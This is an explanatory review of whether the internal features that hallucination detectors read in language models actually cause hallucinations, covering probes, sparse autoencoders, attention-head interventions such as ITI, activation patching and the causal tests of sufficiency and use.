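# Whether the internal features that detect hallucination also cause it

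## What hallucination detectors read and how researchers edit it

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its answers are sometimes fluent, confident and wrong, and researchers call these answers hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the model to a student in a hard exam. They argue that the model guesses because training and grading both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

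While a model computes an answer, it produces many intermediate numbers, some of which differ between true and false answers. A hallucination detector is a small classifier that takes such numbers as input and scores how likely the answer is to be wrong. These detectors work well enough that many researchers have tried to remove errors by editing the numbers themselves, which makes sense only if the numbers help cause the errors. Most of the experiments use open models, whose weights anyone can download, with 70 billion parameters or fewer.

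### Hallucination and abstention

A factual hallucination is a fluent, confident answer that is false about the world. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a user asks about a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, and the model describes its unique collections of novels.

A contextual hallucination is an answer that contradicts the document in the prompt or is not supported by it. In another of Bang and colleagues' examples, the prompt includes a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. The user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. This answer is a contextual hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games did take place in Paris.

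The distinction matters because fixing one problem can worsen the other. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, imagines a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a question about who holds it today. An answer that copies the name is faithful to the passage but factually wrong. An edit that made a model rely more on its documents would produce more such errors.

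Bang and colleagues call the contextual kind "intrinsic" and use "extrinsic" for answers inconsistent with the training data, a narrower category than false answers. By their definition, if a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, it has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. Most detector studies simply check each answer against a reference answer or a web search, so they would count Tokyo as an error.

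Abstention is a response that gives no substantive answer. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, count a response as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, claims inability, declines, or rejects the premise of the question. They distinguish abstention from the refusal of harmful requests. "I don't know of a bookstore by that name" would be a correct abstention on the Storyhouse question. Experimenters have to count abstentions separately because an edit can lower the number of false answers just by making the model answer less often.

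### One question inside a transformer

Che and Li use the example question "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?" The correct answer is Sidney Lumet. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the question in a fixed sequence of steps.

It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector. Each one adds something to it, and the running total at each token is the residual stream. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes it as a shared communication channel, from which every component reads and to which it writes back. With x for the stream at one token as it enters a layer, and X for the streams at all tokens so far, the layer performs two additions:

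x̃ = x + Attn(X)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The first addition comes from the attention heads, typically a few dozen per layer. A head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It assigns a weight to each token so far and adds a weighted mixture of the information those tokens hold to the current token's stream. At the end of the question, where the model is about to begin its answer, some heads can put much of their weight on the tokens of the film's title and carry information about the film forward.

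The second addition comes from the feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons. Neuron j has an activation zⱼ, a single number that depends on the input, and an output vector wⱼ that training has fixed. The block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its activation:

MLP(x̃) = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ

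After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts these scores into probabilities. If "Sidney" has the highest probability, the model usually chooses it. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

*NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) cites earlier work by Yu and colleagues that traced factual errors to two points along this path. The MLPs in the lower layers may fail to add the relevant facts at the tokens that name the subject, or the attention heads in the upper layers may fail to extract the answer from those tokens.

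### Where a detector can read

Any measurable signal inside this computation can serve as a feature for a detector. The commonest choice is the residual stream. A probe is a small classifier trained on internal activations to predict a label, here whether the answer is false. In its linear form it multiplies each number in the stream h by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

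p = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w define a direction in the space of possible streams, and the probe's score rises as the stream moves along that direction. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) attach such a probe about 95% of the way through the model's layers and score every token as the model writes it. To get the labels, they had a second language model with web search check each name, date and citation in thousands of long answers.

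A detector can also read a single attention head. *Lookback Lens* (2024) does this for contextual hallucination with one ratio per head:

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

Here A(context) is the head's average attention weight on the tokens of the supplied text, and A(new) is its average weight on the tokens the model has written so far. A head that gives an average of 0.02 to the supplied text and 0.06 to the model's own words has a ratio of 0.25. Low ratios suggest that the model is continuing its own text and attending little to the supplied text. A logistic regression over the ratios of all heads gives the final score, and *LEMON* (2026) still uses the method as a baseline. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) found that particular heads separate false answers from true ones, and that averaging over all the heads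 in a layer largely hides the difference.

A detector can also read the activations of individual neurons. Derogar Odolou and colleagues rank neurons by how much their average contribution differs between true and false answers, then train a classifier on the highest-ranked ones. They read the neurons at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins its answer.

Single neurons are hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to get around this. It rewrites an activation vector a as a much longer list z in which only a few entries are active, and then rebuilds a from that list:

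z = ReLU(Wₑ(a − bₑ) + cₑ)

â = W_d z + b_d

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖a − â‖² plus a penalty on the total size of z, which keeps most entries at zero. Each entry of z is an SAE latent, and the matching column of W_d is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Many latents have a readable meaning, such as references to a programming language. Zhao warns against treating latents as the model's true components, because reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. Latents still make compact detectors. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranks latents by how much information each carries about whether a document-based answer is a hallucination, and builds its detector from the top few.

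### Scoring a detector

Most studies report a detector's quality as its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random error above a random correct answer. Suppose a detector gives five errors and five correct answers these scores:

| Answers | Scores |
|---|---|
| Errors | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Correct | 0.65, 0.40, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 |

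There are 25 ways to pair an error with a correct answer. The errors at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 each outrank all five correct answers, which makes 15 wins. The error at 0.60 outranks four and the error at 0.30 outranks two. That is 21 wins out of 25, an AUROC of 0.84. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank correct answers above errors. For example, Derogar Odolou and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B whether its own answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions built on common misconceptions, were correct, and the resulting score had an AUROC of 0.36.

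AUROC measures only ranking, so a detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. With a cutoff of 0.5, the detector in the table catches four in five wrong answers and flags one in five correct answers. If only 20 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the same rates would mean that it caught 16 errors and flagged 196 correct answers, and its AUROC would be unchanged.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues scored 0.87 at detecting invented names, dates and citations in long answers. A variant that also trains small add-on weights inside the model scored 0.90. Semantic entropy, an established method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.71. A human checker agreed with the labels used for scoring in only 84% of 50 cases, but the gap between the probes and semantic entropy is too wide for labeling errors to explain.

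Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared probe locations in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On trivia questions, non-linear probes scored between 0.82 and 0.84 on the final-layer residual stream and between 0.83 and 0.84 on a few thousand selected neurons. They also tested randomly drawn neurons, a check that many detection papers omit. On the dataset they had used for selection, linear probes on random sets of the same size did slightly better than probes on the selected neurons, for example 0.829 against 0.825 in Mistral-7B. Careful selection clearly helped only with very small sets, and mainly on the trivia questions. So the information that predicts an error is spread over many neurons, and a neuron's inclusion in a successful detector is weak evidence that it has a special role.

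### Three ways to edit a model

To find out what a feature does, researchers change it and watch the output. They use three basic edits.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. If a head or neuron adds the vector c to the stream x, the edited stream is

x′ = x − c + c₀

where c₀ is the replacement: zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other input (a choice that can change the result). If the model then stops making an error, the component may have had a part in it.

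Steering adds a chosen direction d to the stream while the model generates text:

x′ = x + αd

The direction can be an SAE latent's column of W_d, or the average residual stream on one class of inputs minus the average on another. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. The formula doesn't limit α. In one published experiment that Che and Li re-examine, α was large enough to make the added vector about twice as long as the residual stream, which pushes the feature far beyond its natural range (the values it takes on ordinary inputs).

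Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. If A and B are two prompts and s is a site in the model, such as the MLP output of one layer at one token, the edit to the run on B is

xₛ′(B) = xₛ(A)

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the state at s, then runs the Colosseum prompt, replacing the state at s with the saved one. If this makes the model more likely to answer "Paris", the site carries information about which landmark is in the prompt. What the experiment can find depends on the choice of prompts. For example, patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would pick out the sites that store the language of the sentence.

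Zhao gives a standard measure of the result, which is the fraction of the gap between the two unedited runs that the patch closes. Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is +4 on the Louvre prompt and −4 on the Colosseum prompt, and the patch raises the Colosseum figure to 0. The patch has closed 4 points of the 8-point gap, so the score is 0.5.

### Cause, by-product or accompaniment

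Suppose a model names the wrong director for an obscure film, and a probe on its residual stream flags the answer. The probe may be reading a cause of the error, such as a signal at the film's title that marks the film as familiar and leads later layers to produce a name instead of "I don't know". It may be reading a by-product, such as a trace of the failed recall that no later component uses. Or it may be reading something that only correlates with the error. For example, if most of the errors in the probe's training data concerned films from the 1930s, the probe could do well by detecting the decade.

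All three probes could have an AUROC of 0.87, but we would expect a modest change to the signal to change the answer only if that signal is the cause.

Published detection work does not always distinguish these possibilities. *HalluSAE* (2026), which detects hallucinations from SAE latents, concludes that a small set of latents "predominantly" drives them. Its evidence is correlational, since it shows that latents highly active in hallucinated cases account for most of the rise in a quantity the paper calls potential energy. Derogar Odolou and colleagues are more careful, and state that without an intervention their results cannot establish that the selected neurons produce or prevent hallucinations.

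However, Che and Li point out that a large enough edit can bring in pathways the model does not ordinarily use, so a feature that changes the answer under steering may play little part in it otherwise. They therefore divide the loose idea that a feature "drives" a behaviour into four claims (association, control, sufficiency and use), each with its own test.

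## What it means for a feature to drive a hallucination

Che and Li define their four claims over pairs of inputs. Each pair has a target input c₁, on which some behaviour B should be common, and a similar comparison input c₀, on which B should be rarer. In their main example, B is abstention. The target asks about an entity the model does not know, and the comparison asks the same type of question about one it knows. A researcher who studies false answers directly could define B as a false answer and pair questions the model gets wrong with similar ones it gets right.

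In an unedited run, the feature Z has the natural value Z₁ on the target and Z₀ on the comparison.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence that Che and Li ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Z differs between inputs that show B and inputs that do not | The difference reappears on new inputs, with the site and the labels fixed beforehand |
| Control | Some edit of Z changes B | The effect matches the prediction at a value the researcher has measured after the edit and compared with the natural range |
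| Sufficiency | Giving Z its natural value from a target input reproduces B on the comparison input | The fraction of the natural difference in B that this edit reproduces |
| Use | The model's own computation of B depends on the natural value of Z | The fraction of the difference that disappears without that value, or of an earlier edit's effect that restoring it reverses |

In the ordinary sense, a feature "drives" a hallucination if the model uses it to produce the hallucination. Showing that editing the feature changes the answer is not enough to establish this, since many edits can disturb an answer. Showing that adding the feature is sufficient to cause a hallucination is not enough either, because a model may respond to a signal that a researcher supplies and still rely mainly on other signals when no one intervenes.

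### Installation, removal and rescue

Let Y(c, z) be the behaviour on input c when an edit sets the feature to z. If z is the feature's own natural value, the edit changes nothing. The natural contrast is the average difference between the two unedited inputs, where E stands for the average over all pairs:

Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison input. Removal copies the comparison's value into the target input. Che and Li express both effects as fractions of the natural contrast:

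ρ_install = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

ρ_remove = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Suppose a model abstains on 70% of questions about unknown entities and on 20% of questions about known ones, so that Δ is 50 percentage points. Installation raises the 20% to 26%, and removal lowers the 70% to 60%. Then

ρ_install = (26 − 20) / 50 = 0.12

ρ_remove = (70 − 60) / 50 = 0.20

The feature's natural value reproduces about an eighth of the difference between unknown and known entities. The other 44 points depend on something else, either alone or in combination with the feature. Removal shows that the model's abstentions depend on the feature to some extent, but four-fifths of the difference survives without it. It would be a mistake to call this feature the mechanism of abstention. (The fractions that Che and Li measured for two published entity latents are about this small, and none of those effects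 was clearly different from zero.)

On 100 pairs, an installation effect of 6 points is a net change of six answers, so sampling error matters. Che and Li therefore report a 95% interval for every fraction, and they run the tests only if the interval for Δ excludes zero.

The fractions are also averages. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that ablation and patching support claims about average effects over a set of prompts, but that claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt are much harder to verify. In the invented example, a removal fraction of 0.20 could come from a feature that determines the outcome on one unknown-entity question in ten and has no effect on the other nine.

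Downstream rescue is a test in two steps. The researcher first makes an edit U early in the model, on the target input, that changes both the feature and the behaviour. The researcher then restores the feature to its natural value at a later layer and leaves U in place. With Y_U for the behaviour under U alone and Y_UR for the behaviour after the restoration, the fraction of U's effect that the restoration reverses is

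ρ_rescue = E[Y_UR − Y_U] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

If U lowers abstention from 70% to 30%, and restoring the feature brings it back to 46%, the fraction recovered is 16/40, or 0.40. Che and Li use ρ_install as the sufficiency strength and the larger of ρ_remove and ρ_rescue as the use strength. In this example, the use strength would be 0.40, but without the rescue test we could say only that it was at least 0.20.

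All three fractions depend on how the researcher writes the new value into the model. For a direction v in the residual stream x, Che and Li change only the part of the stream that lies along v, so that its projection on v becomes the desired number q:

x′ = x + (q − v · x) v / ‖v‖²

There is more than one reasonable rule for setting a group of SAE latents to requested values, and the choice can matter a lot. Che and Li tested 147 latents that help Pythia-70M choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". When they wrote the values through the autoencoder's output directions, installation scored 0.95, removal 0.95 and rescue 0.88. A second rule matched the requested latent values far more closely, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the latents, so a closer match in the latents is not necessarily a more natural edit. The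 first rule's scores also show that fractions near 1 are attainable, at least for a point of grammar in a model with only 70 million parameters.

### How a feature in use can fail the tests

A large removal or rescue fraction is evidence that the model uses a feature, but a small fraction is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates. Suppose several attention heads each write a signal when an entity is unfamiliar, and a later layer produces an abstention if enough of these signals are present. To run the rescue test on one head, A, a researcher switches off all the signals with an early edit and then restores only A's.

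| The later layer abstains if | Removal of A | Rescue by A |
|---|---|---|
| at least one of two signals is present | 0 | 1 |
| both of two signals are present | 1 | 0 |
| at least two of three signals are present | 0 | 0 |

If either head's signal is enough to make the model abstain, removing head A has no effect because the second head still provides a signal, but restoring A alone brings the abstention back. If both signals are required, removing A stops the abstention, but restoring A alone has no effect. Che and Li take the larger of the two fractions because each test can miss what the other finds.

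In the last row, both tests return zero even though the later layer uses A's signal on every unfamiliar entity. Only editing two heads at once would reveal their part. Such redundancy is a practical concern because researchers have found components in real models that make up for the loss of others. A low use strength therefore indicates little dependence on the feature under these particular edits, but the feature may still play a part.

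### The argument from prediction to cause

The usual case for a feature that drives hallucinations has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The feature predicts errors.
2. It is present before the model gives its answer.
3. Editing it changes the answer.
4. Therefore the feature drives the error.

All three premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Researchers who studied grammar in language models ran into this problem years before anyone used the same methods to build hallucination detectors. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traced it to researchers training the probe separately, after the model is finished, so that its score would be the same whether or not the model used the information. Huang makes the same distinction for truth probes, whose results concern what a researcher can read out of a model, while an intervention supports a stronger claim.

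### Prediction from a common cause

A third factor can produce both the signal and the error. Suppose half the questions in a test concern rare facts and half common ones, and the model gets 60% of the rare ones wrong and 10% of the common ones. An internal signal responds to unusual names, so it is high on 80% of the rare questions and 20% of the common ones. It has no other connection with errors.

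Suppose a model is wrong 50% of the time when an internal signal is high and 20% of the time when it is low, which makes the signal a useful detector. But the error rate is 60% on rare questions and 10% on common ones, regardless of the signal. The signal detects errors only because it is high more often on rare questions, and switching it off would not change any answers. Che and Li found a real case of this pattern. Calling an entity by its common name raised both accuracy and a known-entity latent, but copying only the latent's value recovered none of the accuracy gain.

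Comparing equally rare questions would reveal this common cause but not one the researcher hadn't thought of, which is a good reason to intervene on the feature.

A probe can also score well by learning things the researcher did not intend. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe on those tags, which a probe can learn only by memorising which word has which tag. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. The neural network's accuracy on the real tags is therefore poor evidence about how ELMo represents grammar, because it could learn almost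 any labelling of the words.

A hallucination probe could memorise names in a similar way, but the random-tag check can't be applied directly to a probe for whether an answer is true. Belinkov notes that the check suits properties of single words and is harder to apply to whole sentences.

### Information that no later component reads

Timing rules out one alternative, that the answer produced the signal. It does not show that the signal helped produce the answer. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, prove the point with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers i, j and k, and computes three internal values:

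h₁ = i + j

h₂ = i + j + k

h₃ = k

output = 0 · h₁ + 1 · h₂ + 0 · h₃

For the input (1, 2, 3), the internal values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on h₁ recovers the sum of the first two numbers perfectly before the network gives its output. But the output weight on h₁ is zero, so h₁ doesn't affect the output.

Geiger and colleagues detect such cases with interchange interventions, which are activation patches whose effect is predicted in advance. A researcher first proposes an algorithm that the network might implement, such as adding the first two numbers and then adding the third. If h₁ holds the partial sum, replacing its value on (1, 2, 3) with its value on (4, 5, 6), which is 9, should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The output stays at 6, so the hypothesis about h₁ is wrong.

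The algorithm would be a causal abstraction of the network if the network's output had matched the algorithm's prediction for every such exchange, at each site that the hypothesis names. Every intervention on a step of the algorithm would then have an equivalent intervention inside the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) later extended the theory to cover ablation, sparse autoencoders and steering. Che and Li still exchange natural values, but they don't require a complete algorithm, which nobody has for hallucination. They measure how much of one behavioural difference a single feature accounts for.

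Larger networks also hold information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. A probe could still identify the tense of new sentences from one network's states with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this information seems to have come from the word vectors used at the start of training. In a related experiment with random starting vectors, accuracy was about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

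Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went further and deleted information from a model to test whether the model used it. They studied BERT, which predicts words from the surrounding sentence. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions the probe relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could do appreciably better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

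| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after deletion | Word prediction after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words. Deleting part of speech did far more damage than deleting random directions, which is good evidence that BERT's word prediction depends on it. Deleting phrase starts did no damage, although the probe read them with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Deleting grammatical relations (last row) removed 738 directions and did only slightly more damage than deleting 738 random ones, so the large drop would be misleading without the random control.

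The result for phrase starts applies only to the state from which BERT predicts words, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have processed the information. BERT's input also included the word it was predicting. When that word was hidden, deleting the phrase-start information lowered BERT's accuracy by about one percentage point.

Amnesic probing is similar to Che and Li's removal test, but it erases part of the model's state, which can leave the model in a condition that no ordinary input produces. Che and Li instead replace the feature's value with one from another input.

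Probes can still help find causes, but a probe's accuracy does not show whether the model uses the feature it found. Belinkov's review also describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a model's states and found that the model became better at matching verbs to their subjects.

### Edits that create the effect they measure

A successful edit on its own establishes only control, though it looks like the strongest of the three premises. Suppose a feature ranges from 0 to 30 on ordinary inputs, and a later neuron that pushes the model towards abstention activates only when the feature exceeds 50. Steering the feature to 100 will reliably cause abstentions. But the neuron never activates on ordinary inputs, so the feature has no effect through it there. This is why Che and Li test both sufficiency and use only at values they have observed on unedited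 inputs.

Natural values do not remove the problem entirely. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch along a single direction can succeed by accident. The direction may combine two parts. The first differs between the two prompts, but later components do not use it. The second could change the output, but is normally the same on both prompts. The patch takes the difference from the first part and applies it to both, which activates a dormant pathway. The output then changes as if the researcher had found a feature the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is less likely in the residual stream, where Che and Li make their edits, than inside the MLP blocks.

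### Stating the assumptions

Inferring a mechanism from an edit therefore always requires assumptions about what else the edit did. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers should state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the data. They list three for activation patching: the components under study account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate dormant parallel pathways, and the behavioural score reflects the property of interest. Their slogan "Validation is not identification" means that a large patching effect can occur even if any of these assumptions is false.

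Lin and Liu audited ten papers on the internal workings of neural networks and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions. Eight of the ten fully or partly treated a success measure, such as the size of an ablation effect, as if it settled the causal question. Lin and Liu chose the small sample deliberately, and only one person coded it. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but this adds little evidence because its coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could hardly have found a section in the main text.

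The proposed remedy is still sensible. A paper would state whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test or stress-test the central ones, and explain how the conclusion changes if they fail. For a latent that supposedly drives hallucination, the assumptions would include that the edit acts only through routes the latent ordinarily affects, and that a fall in false answers is not just the result of the model abstaining more often.

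Some researchers reply that this work is engineering and needs no theory of causal inference. Lin and Liu accept this for papers that make no causal claim. A developer who wants fewer false answers can show that editing a feature reduces them, report the side effects, and leave open whether the model uses that feature.

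## Attention heads that separate true from false answers

Much of the hope that features that detect hallucination can also be used to control it comes from one experiment on attention heads, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They suspected that a model may represent how likely a statement is to be true even while it writes a falsehood. If some heads carry that information, shifting their outputs towards "true" might make the model's answers more truthful.

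### From a probe on every head to an edit

The method, ITI for short, needs a few hundred labelled examples and has five steps:

1. Join each question to a true or a false answer, run the text through the model, and save every head's output at the last token. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each text gives 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers.
2. Train a separate linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones.
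3. Rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on questions held back from training. The best head reached 83.3%.
4. Keep the top heads, typically 48, and leave the rest alone.
5. While the model writes, shift the output of each chosen head at every new token.

For a head with output o, the shift is

o′ = o + ασθ

Here θ is a direction of length 1 that points from false towards true, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α is a strength that all the chosen heads share. Researchers set α and the number of heads by trying several combinations on validation questions. For LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues used α = 15. A shift of 15 standard deviations moves a head's output far outside its natural range, so a change in the answers is evidence only that the shift can control them.

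The main test was TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. ITI raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a LLaMA model tuned to follow instructions, and from 30.5% to 42.3% on LLaMA-7B itself. In a review of training-free interventions, Can Huang notes that the LLaMA-7B edit also raised the model's cross-entropy on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.41, making it worse at predicting that text.

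The choice of θ made a large difference. Shifting the heads along the probe's weights gave a score of only about 35% on LLaMA-7B, even though those weights were trained to separate true from false. The 42.3% came from a simpler direction, the average output on true answers minus the average on false ones. A random direction in the same heads gave about 31%, hardly better than no edit.

### Why equally good classifiers can be unequal edits

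In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trace the difference to features unrelated to truth. A model whose state is only two numbers can show the problem. In this example, a change from false to true adds (2, 0) to the state, a formal style adds (0.6, 0.8), and an informal style subtracts (0.6, 0.8).

| Statement | State | Score by difference of means | Score by logistic regression |
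|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| True, informal | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| False, formal | (−0.4, 0.8) | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| False, informal | (−1.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | −0.8 |

The difference of means points along (1, 0), so its score is the first number. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, finds the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Here that direction is (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to style, so style does not affect the score. Both probes classify all four statements correctly.

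The two directions are not equivalent as edits. Adding (2, 0) to the false formal statement gives (1.6, 0.8), the state of a true formal statement. Moving the logistic probe's score from −0.8 to 0.8 instead requires adding 1.6 × (0.8, −0.6), or (1.28, −0.96), which gives (0.88, −0.16). None of the four statements produces that state, because the edit has changed style as well as truth. If later layers read only the first number, this edit has 64% of the effect of a real change in truth. If they read the first number plus half the second, it has 40%. The two edits are equally effective only if later layers read along the probe's direction.

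Marks and Tegmark prove the general relation for unlimited data and classes with the same spread:

θ_LR ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The vectors μ₊ and μ₋ are the average states for true and false statements, and Σ is the covariance of the states around those averages. Multiplying the difference μ₊ − μ₋ by Σ⁻¹ tilts it away from unrelated variation. This helps a classifier, but there is no reason to expect the model's state to move along the tilted direction when a statement changes from false to true. Marks and Tegmark call a probe that uses the plain difference a mass-mean probe.

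The experimenters tested both kinds of probe on LLaMA-2 models, using the residual stream instead of single heads. The prompt contained two labelled statements about Spanish words and then a third, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", which the model had to label TRUE or FALSE. Activation patching had already shown that the states affecting the model's answer were at the end of the third statement. At each of those states, the experimenters added the probe's direction if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. They scaled the direction so that adding it would change the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one.

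Their measure, the normalised indirect effect, is the same kind of fraction as the standard patching score. The probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE differs between true and false statements, and the measure is the share of that gap that the edit closes. At 1, the model labels edited false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones, or edited true statements FALSE as confidently as it does false ones.

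| Probe's training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities and countries | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
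| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean directions had far larger effects, although the truth probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was much smaller, and the logistic directions were slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false.

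The last two rows show control probes, which Marks and Tegmark trained on text that was neither true nor false but ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes were poor at detecting truth across the datasets, but in the smaller model the mass-mean version turned false into true almost as well as the city probe did (0.70 against 0.77). Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so some of the effect probably comes from plausibility. Plausibility can't explain all of it, because the same control reached only 0.27 at turning true into false in the larger model, where the truth probes reached 0.89 or more.

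*The Geometry of Truth* covered only LLaMA-2, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) repeated the test on newer models. In Mistral-7B, the effects were between 0.65 and 0.89 on the city and Spanish statements, and a direction from the base model worked about as well in the instruction-tuned version as that version's own direction.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect models to use such a direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The network learned to separate the two because this helped it predict later text. But a network that learns the distinction this way would use it to continue a false passage with more falsehoods, which differs from using it to avoid errors.

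### What a higher TruthfulQA score means

Labelling a supplied statement is also a different task from answering a question, so evidence that the model hallucinates less has to come from tests such as TruthfulQA. A higher score on these tests could mean that the model makes fewer false statements, hedges more, or picks the true answer more often from a supplied list.

Hedging is a concern because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, though uninformative. Li and colleagues found that stronger edits made answers more truthful but less helpful. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports the same tradeoff for a related method on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, where truthfulness kept rising and informativeness fell as the number of edited heads and the strength of the edits increased.

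Hedging is unlikely to explain all of the Alpaca result, however. If nearly all of Alpaca's original answers were informative, about a third of them were true. Replacing false answers with "no comment" would raise the share of truthful answers and lower the share of informative ones by the same amount. The product of the two shares could then reach at most about 0.66 × 0.66, or 44%, well short of 65.1%, so many answers must have become both truthful and informative.

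A joint score can also rise while the model makes more false statements. Huang's review cites DoLa, a method that contrasts the predictions of different layers. On LLaMA-33B, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the share that were truthful fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

The multiple-choice version scores a model on the probabilities it gives to supplied answers, and the model doesn't write an answer itself. A model can give a true answer more probability than a false one and still write a third answer when answering freely. Gains on this version are therefore weak evidence about hallucination.

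The original gains have also been hard to reproduce on models with a better baseline. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, applied ITI to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On 100 questions, the share of answers that were truthful rose from 66% to 68%, the share that were informative fell from 69% to 65%, and the share that were both fell from 59% to 56%. These changes are too small to distinguish from noise. Sun tried strengths only up to 5, so a stronger edit might have done more. The scores also depended heavily on which language model graded the answers and what instructions it was given, with the share of unedited answers judged both truthful and informative coming out at 59%, 70% or 83%.

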